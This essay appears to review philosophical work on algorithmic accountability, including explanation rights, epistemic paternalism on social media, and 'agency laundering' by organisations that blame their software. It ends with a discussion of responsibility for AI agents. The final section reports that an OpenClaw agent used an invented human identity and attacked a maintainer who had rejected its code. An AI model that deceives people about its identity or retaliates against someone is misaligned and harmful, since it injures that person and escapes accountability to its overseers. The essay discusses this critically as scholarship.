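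Cognitive agency is the ability to work out what to believe and feel about one's situation, and it matters even when nothing more can be done. The philosopher Thomas Hill argued that a well-meant lie can wrong people because it stops them from understanding their own lives. Pham and his co-authors extend this argument to withholding important facts. On their account, Arroyo had a claim to know how the screening worked even after it was too late to change the result. Such an understanding usually requires less technical detail than a legal challenge does.

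They favour counterfactual explanations, a method from Sandra Wachter and colleagues, for many cases. Arroyo might have heard that the complex refused Mikhail because his record showed one criminal charge, and would have accepted him without it. Such an explanation is easy to produce and reveals no trade secrets. Arroyo would have learned what to contest, but not whether it was right to reject a severely disabled man over an old charge.

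They argue that Loomis had a claim to confirmation that his data were accurate, evidence that the tool worked for people like him, and an explanation of his score, all of which he or his lawyers could have used on appeal. They think the courts did respect his cognitive agency, because the trial judge gave separate reasons for the sentence. This is perhaps too generous, since a judge's stated reasons may not show how much high risk scores influenced the sentence. The Houston teachers had a claim to have errors corrected and to receive enough detail to challenge their scores or explain them to another employer.

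All these claims are defeasible, meaning strong enough reasons can override them. The authors say the claims get stronger as the stakes rise and weaker as information becomes harder to provide, but they do not say when trade secrecy or cost should override them. They establish that institutions need a good reason not to explain a decision, which is less than a right to an explanation in every case.

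### Who gave them the power?

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) do not discuss the book, but in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* they argue that before asking whether a person or company uses an automated system fairly, we should ask why they are entitled to decide at all. COMPAS is one of their examples. It gave Northpointe influence over detention decisions that had belonged to the state, and it made judges' use of their own power more complex and opaque. A more accurate or even-handed score would not address these objections.

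This better describes part of what bothers people about Loomis. Nobody elected Northpointe, and its choices about what to measure affected how a court saw him. But authorisation alone would not be enough either. Houston's school board already had the power to dismiss teachers, and Stone and Mittelstadt assume that existing legitimate powers need no fresh approval. The software company's influence may have been new, but the teachers' main grievance was that the district acted on numbers nobody could check or correct. The four considerations capture that grievance better. The approaches are compatible, because Rubel, Castro and Pham present their criteria only as necessary conditions.

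### Correcting what users see

Castro, Pham and Rubel also argue that respect for autonomy can justify interfering with what people see online. *Epistemic Paternalism Online* starts from the worry that personalised feeds enclose users in epistemic bubbles, which leave out relevant sources of information. The book goes on to discuss Click-Gap, a 2019 change to Facebook's news feed that demoted links to websites that received far more of their traffic from Facebook than from the rest of the internet. The theory was that such sites had gamed the feed without earning authority elsewhere.

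Pham and his co-authors call this epistemic paternalism: acting to improve people's knowledge or beliefs regardless of what they want. They think it was justified because users could still post and follow whatever they liked, and most people want their beliefs to be accurate. Publishers of false stories lost some reach, but they had no strong claim to it, and false stories about vaccines could make people serily ill. To show that such policies work, they cite a roughly 75 per cent fall in the sharing of fake news after Facebook banned it from advertisements. That was a different policy, so the fall is weak evidence of how well Click-Gap worked.

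They would go further with echo chambers, groups that also teach members to distrust outsiders. Their example is a Reddit forum for men who blamed women for their loneliness, which the site banned in 2017 for encouraging violence. They suggest Reddit could have acted earlier by linking such forums to opposing views or by limiting moderators' power to ban people for being women or for disagreeing.

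Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, objects that a company like Facebook is not in the right relationship with its users to be paternalistic towards them, as a parent may be towards a child. Donohue also thinks the definition of paternalism is too broad, because it would count a driver as paternalistic for stopping at a red light purely for a pedestrian's sake, without caring whether the pedestrian wanted that. Donohue adds that if paternalism is the worry, a company could avoid it by ceasing to care about its users and acting only for profit.

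On Donohue's alternative account, paternalism is troubling when someone takes over a decision that properly belongs to another person. Decisions about how to arrange a news feed belong partly to the company, partly to users and partly to society, so Facebook may owe users more control over them. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Pham and his coauthors also conclude that whether a policy is acceptable should not depend on whether it is labeled "paternalism". But Donohue identifies a real gap in their argument, since showing that users could reasonably endorse a change does not show that the company may make it without asking them. As with COMPAS, the argument does not address who should decide.

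### Manipulation and elections

Rubel, Castro and Pham take up this question for governments in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* (2021). Adapting an account by the philosopher Fabienne Peter, they argue that political power becomes legitimate through processes that depend on citizens' autonomy. Roughly, a decision can be legitimate because people can know there are good grounds for it, or because it expresses the democratic will. Disinformation can block the first route by undermining what citizens know, and manipulation can block the second by interfering with how they choose.

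Their examples include Cambridge Analytica, which aimed political advertising at narrow groups of voters, and the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread disinformation on social media. Pham, Rubel and Castro return to both in *Social media, emergent manipulation, and political legitimacy* (2022), a chapter published a year after the book. They argue that such campaigns wrong individuals and also threaten the legitimacy of the political order. They call the mechanism emergent manipulation.

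They say that both organisations had a significant effect on democratic politics, but this is doubtful for at least some of the Russian campaign. In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues reported that 1 per cent of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to the agency's accounts in 2016. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. An argument about legitimacy needs to show damage to the process as a whole, even if it does not need to show that any particular voter changed sides.

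### The rules in 2026

European law has moved towards the book's position on information. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how a system used their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a formula is not. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation for many high-risk uses, including some in employment and criminal justice. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for those uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

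The United States has no comparable general right. From January 2027, California will require businesses that use automated tools for important decisions about jobs, housing or loans to notify people and explain the result on request. Those rules cover businesses, so they would not have helped a defendant like Loomis against a court or the Houston teachers against a public school district.

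## Who must answer when an organisation points to its algorithm?

When a decision goes badly, an organisation can blame the software behind it. Pham and his co-authors call one form of this "agency laundering", in which someone obscures their own moral responsibility by having a process or technology act, so that others cannot demand an account. The name comes from money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of an honest business so that all of it looks legal. *The Responsibilities of Agents* (Rubel, Castro and Pham 2021) gives the latest version of the argument, which concerns the people who deploy automated systems more than the people those systems affect.

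### What it means to be responsible

In a story by H. L. A. Hart, a ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the captain's employer has to pay for the lost lives and property.

Rubel and colleagues use the story to distinguish three kinds of responsibility. The captain has role responsibility, because the job includes looking out for bad weather and obstacles. The captain has causal responsibility too, because any proper explanation of the wreck must mention the drinking. Capacity responsibility depends on the captain's state of mind and knowledge. A captain who drank because of severe clinical anxiety might lack it, and so might one who had no access to the relevant facts. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if all three are present. Even an incapacitated captain may be to blame for an earlier choice that led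 to the incapacity, an idea philosophers call tracing.

Peter Strawson connected responsibility with the attitudes people take towards one another, such as resentment and admiration. Passengers might admire a captain who brought them through a storm, but if an autopilot did it they could only be impressed or relieved. Marina Oshana added that resentment is appropriate when someone ought to explain their behaviour, and that the resentment does not make them responsible. Rubel and his co-authors hold a similar view, that being responsible means being open to demands for one's reasons. Someone who blocks those demands therefore does a distinct wrong, even if the decision was good.

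### The department chair

On their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency when five things are true:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It arranges for something else (a process, a person or another organisation) to help cause what happens there.
3. It implies or states that this other thing has a morally important quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
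4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the outcome itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events it is responsible for.

The main example involves a committee instead of an algorithm. A department chair at an imaginary university wants to abolish phlogiston studies, named after a substance that early chemists wrongly thought burning things gave off. She has the authority to do it alone, but to avoid her colleagues' anger she hands the curriculum to a committee of people who she knows want the subject gone. When the subject's supporters complain, she replies that it was the committee's decision. Abolishing the subject may have been reasonable, but she acts wrongly by giving colleagues who ask for her reasons an account of the committee's deliberations, when her real reason for appointing it was to fix the result.

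In a variation called "Democratic Chair", she still wants the subject gone, and it has so few supporters that any full committee would vote against it. This time she delegates because she believes the department should be governed democratically. The first three conditions still hold, and the fourth plausibly does too, since the committee may hide her part in raising the question. Only the fifth fails, because she only has to explain why she formed the committee, and she can do that honestly.

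This condition is the main improvement on the first version of the idea, in Rubel, Pham and Castro's 2019 conference paper *Agency Laundering and Algorithmic Decision Systems*. Roughly, that paper held that people launder their agency if they have both de facto and de jure power, give the de facto power to something that looks neutral, and so obscure their own authority. Both chairs could fit that description. Because the journal article ties laundering to responsibility, its account counts only the first chair as laundering agency.

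### Facebook's advertising categories

In 2017 journalists at ProPublica used Facebook's automated system to buy an advertisement aimed at antisemites. They found a category called "Jew hater" with more than 2,200 members. The system flagged the audience as too small and suggested adding people interested in the "Second Amendment", presumably because the two groups overlapped. The journalists added other antisemitic categories, and Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes. The company explained that algorithms had built the categories from what users wrote in their profiles. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote, "We never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way."

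Rubel and colleagues call this a clear case of laundering. Facebook was responsible for its advertising platform and let algorithms choose and suggest audiences. By selling advertisements with almost no human checks, it implied that those audiences were relevant and acceptable. In its explanation, Facebook then drew attention to the algorithms and away from its decision to save money on staff who might have caught the problem.

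They answer several objections:

- Users wrote the hateful categories, and advertisers could choose them. Those people are to blame for what they did, but their guilt does not settle what Facebook must answer for.
- Facebook might claim to be a mere conduit for other people's messages. But this case concerns what it sells to advertisers, and it already removes some content and restricts some advertisements.
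- Facebook may only have been negligent. In that case it laundered a smaller degree of responsibility, which depends on what it could reasonably have known.
- Perhaps no employee meant to discriminate. The book replies that a company's responsibility is not just the sum of its developers' intentions, and that organisations running complex systems have a duty to imagine how they might go wrong.
- Perhaps only individuals can be responsible, and companies cannot. If so, the individuals at Facebook laundered their agency.

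Rubel and his co-authors are least convincing when they reply that Facebook's promise to fix the problem shows that the problem was within the company's control. That is true, but a company that describes what went wrong and promises to correct it has at least begun to give an account. They also concede that Sandberg's statement was "no doubt true", whereas the chair misleads her colleagues. The verdict therefore depends on how much Facebook had to explain, and the definition gives no standard for an adequate account.

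### Uber's two kinds of prompt

Uber's app has used several methods to keep drivers on the road. It might tell a driver who is about to stop that they have nearly reached their goal of earning $50 in a shift, or offer the next passenger before the current one gets out. It also predicts when Uber is likely to apply surge pricing, the higher fares it charges when passengers outnumber available drivers. A driver might follow such a prediction to Times Square on New Year's Eve and find ordinary fares there.

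All these prompts use software to get more work out of drivers, but Rubel and colleagues think only the surge predictions launder agency. The goal reminders exploit drivers' psychology, but Uber doesn't hide that, and a spokesperson described them to *The New York Times* as incentives. They might still be wrong for other reasons. If they worked so well that driving became a kind of addiction, Uber's causal role would be much larger than it appeared, and the reminders might then count as laundering agency too.

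Uber designed the surge pricing system, and its forecasts of demand affect what they predict, even though they look as neutral as a weather report. If enough drivers respond, supply catches up with demand and the higher fares disappear. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of surge pricing: "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." A disappointed driver who gets that answer learns nothing about Uber's part in drawing so many drivers to the same place.

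This is a better example than Facebook because the missing part of the account is easy to identify. It also suggests a remedy, since Uber could tell drivers that its predictions often cancel themselves out. The prompts would still influence drivers, but Uber would no longer hide its role behind the market.

### Why Houston and Loomis differ

Houston's school district defended the value-added scores behind its dismissals as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that pupils' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it. The district told teachers it was dismissing them for being ineffective, but the scores could not establish that they were. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district laundered its agency. They consider this especially serious in a public body, because everyone has a stake in how it runs the schools.

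It is less obvious that the district obscured its own role, because it openly adopted a policy of removing low-scoring teachers, much as the sincere chair openly forms a committee. The reason for the policy was bad but not necessarily hidden. The charge of obscuring its role fits the individual dismissals better. When a teacher asked why they had lost their job, the district could only point to a score that it could not explain and would not recalculate.

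Rubel and his co-authors use Eric Loomis's sentencing as an example of a court that avoided laundering. The judge cited Loomis's COMPAS risk scores but also relied on the conduct behind the dropped charges and on his behaviour under earlier supervision. Without the scores, the judge would still have had stated reasons for the sentence, whereas Houston had no other grounds for its dismissals. They say a judge who had merely written that he agreed with COMPAS would have laundered his agency, even if he had privately thought hard about the case.

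They also rely on the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling, which barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. But that ruling came after the sentence, so while it can help later judges avoid laundering, whether this judge avoided it depends on what he said and thought at the time. Rubel and colleagues admit that he might have been confabulating, sincerely giving his own reasons for a conclusion that came from the score. He would then have hidden the software's influence behind his own judgment. Their definition covers only the reverse, though a defendant would have just as much trouble finding out why he went to prison.

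### Gaps, bias and masking

The best-known rival description of such cases is the responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that some learning machines change their own rules as they run, so nobody has enough control over them to be responsible for what they do. One of his examples is a toy robot that injures a child while learning its way around a new home.

Matthias concentrates on the moment when the robot knocks the child over, while Rubel and colleagues also consider what the manufacturer did earlier. If it sold the toy without fully testing whether it could hurt a toddler, and then says that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the injury, it uses the supposed responsibility gap to launder its agency. This argument works well against a careless manufacturer, but one that tested the toy thoroughly and truthfully reports that nobody could have foreseen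 the accident has given an account of its conduct. Calling that laundering would assume that there are no real responsibility gaps, a question Rubel and his co-authors leave open.

The book also describes pre-emptive laundering, in which someone sets up a system expressly to avoid answering for its results. An agency is not doing this if it adopts a risk tool to replace arbitrary human judgments and admits the tool's biases. Like the sincere chair, the agency must explain why it adopted the tool, but it does not hide that decision.

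Two other related ideas are narrower than agency laundering. In 2016 Maciej Cegłowski described machine learning as "money laundering for bias", because a mathematically neutral program can repeat the prejudice in its data. Agency laundering can hide many other wrongs and doesn't require machine learning. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst use the term "masking" for deliberately hiding discrimination behind data mining. Masking can be part of agency laundering, but it need not involve a special role or a claim that the software is neutral.

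An organisation can shift blame onto people as well as software. Madeleine Elish calls a worker who takes the blame for a larger system's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A company might put someone in a self-driving car who has too little time to prevent an accident. If it then blames that person, it may be laundering its own responsibility through them. Adding human oversight to a system therefore does not guarantee that the right person will answer for it.

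In 2019 Rubel and colleagues denied that they meant "laundering" metaphorically, but the book accepts that it is a metaphor and defends it as a helpful one. Their stronger reply to the objection that it is only a metaphor for dishonesty or secrecy is that the concept identifies who has been wronged. The person a decision affects is usually the one with a claim to an explanation, but anyone with a legitimate interest in an institution, including Houston parents as well as dismissed teachers, can object when it blocks demands for its reasons.

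### Does laundering have to be deliberate?

The definition does not mention intention. Rubel and his co-authors think it allows for inadvertent laundering but leave the moral importance of such cases for later work. In *The Algorithm Decides*, an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, Johnston (2023) argues that laundering is often innocent. An organisation may try to make an opaque system understandable by describing it as though it thinks like a person. People affected by the system may then see the program as the decision-maker and find it harder to challenge the organisation. Johnston concludes that explanations can close responsibility gaps, but only if they avoid this mistake.

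The argument supports a broad reading of the definition, but the example of the two chairs seems to make purpose decisive. Rubel and colleagues clear the second chair because her committee is not a sham set up to avoid giving an account. A better explanation is that her stated reasons match her real ones, while the first chair's do not. Such a mismatch can also happen by accident. A manager who says "the algorithm decided", having forgotten that someone chose the cut-off score, gives teachers an inadequate account without trying to deceive them.

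The broad reading makes "laundering" a much weaker accusation, though, if it covers every unintentionally poor explanation. The American statute against money laundering, which the authors cite, generally applies only to people who know that the money came from crime. It seems best to treat intention as affecting how much someone is to blame, and to reserve the harshest criticism for those who keep giving the same excuse after others have pointed out what it omits.

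### When the software is an agent

Most of the systems in these cases produced a score, a price or a list of categories. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are harder to predict. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) list four features that make a system more agentic: it can pursue a goal without instructions on how to reach it, it affects the world without a human in between, it acts as though it has a measurable objective, and it plans over long periods. They reject the view that developers fully control such systems, but insist that calling a system an agent does not shift moral responsibility away from humans. They point out that the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

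*The Start Button Problem* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. When one person delegates a task to another, some responsibility passes to the second person, who could have refused. An AI system cannot refuse once someone presses the button, so on this view it only executes its input, however adaptive its behaviour, and takes on no responsibility. That is a good reason not to blame the machine, but it does not show that the person who pressed the button should take all the blame. A user may know much less than the developer about what the system tends to do, and capacity responsibility depends on access to such facts.

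The five conditions can be met even when an agent's actions are unpredictable. A drunk captain cannot predict which rock the ship will hit but can know that sailing drunk is dangerous. Likewise, a company may know that it cannot foresee an agent's particular actions, and it can still explain why it gave the agent access to customers' accounts or what it did to limit the damage. It launders its agency if, when asked about these decisions, it talks only about the agent's choices. If it chose the agent for good reasons and explains them openly, it resembles the sincere chair, even if the result is bad.

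*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes the related practical point that anyone who delegates to AI agents must assign responsibility and authority as well as tasks. This gets difficult when the chain of delegation is long. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses RentAHuman, a platform on which AI agents hire people to do physical jobs. A user may give an agent a goal, and the agent may pay a stranger to carry out one step. The stranger helps to cause the result but may not know its purpose, and the user may not know that the stranger exists. If the user wanted that distance to avoid blame, this is pre-emptive laundering. Otherwise, it may be an ordinary case in which several people each knew too little.

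Scholars disagree about whether good design can prevent such failures. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility disappears, result from choices about the technology and the institution. They want public bodies to keep clear lines of human accountability, let staff verify that systems work, and use AI only where it does not damage the institution's legitimacy or long-term stability. They consider a public body negligent if it allows an ethics sink to form.

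Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, reply in effect that some arrangements leave nobody able to answer, however hard people try. They reviewed 15 papers, analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals and drew up 20 questions for detecting such arrangements. When they applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, they found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent with an invented human identity attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed code, and nobody could identify the person running the agent.

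The count of 17 reflects the researchers' own reading of three public sources, so it does not measure how unaccountable OpenClaw is. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes. People choose many of these arrangements, so the disagreement with Schmitz and Bryson is smaller than it first appears. A government office can refuse to buy a system that keeps no proper records, but imposing such a condition on everyone who downloads a free program is much harder.

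The OpenClaw incident shows a limit of the concept of agency laundering. The unknown operator may well be morally responsible, since on Rubel and his co-authors' account a person can owe an explanation even if nobody knows whom to ask. But the third condition requires the operator to present the agent as neutral or reliable, and the operator could avoid answering for it just by staying anonymous. The case is closer to criminals' use of shell companies to conceal who owns their money, which Rubel and colleagues mention in a note but leave out of their definition.

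*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold accountable either an AI agent or someone connected with it, such as its owner "if one can be found". Hart's story offers a precedent for the second option, since the employer had to pay even though it was the captain who got drunk. The law could make owners pay for the harm their agents do, whether or not the owners were at fault. That would compensate victims even where there is a real responsibility gap, but it would require a record of who owns each agent. It also would not give victims the explanation that Pham and his co-authors think victims deserve.
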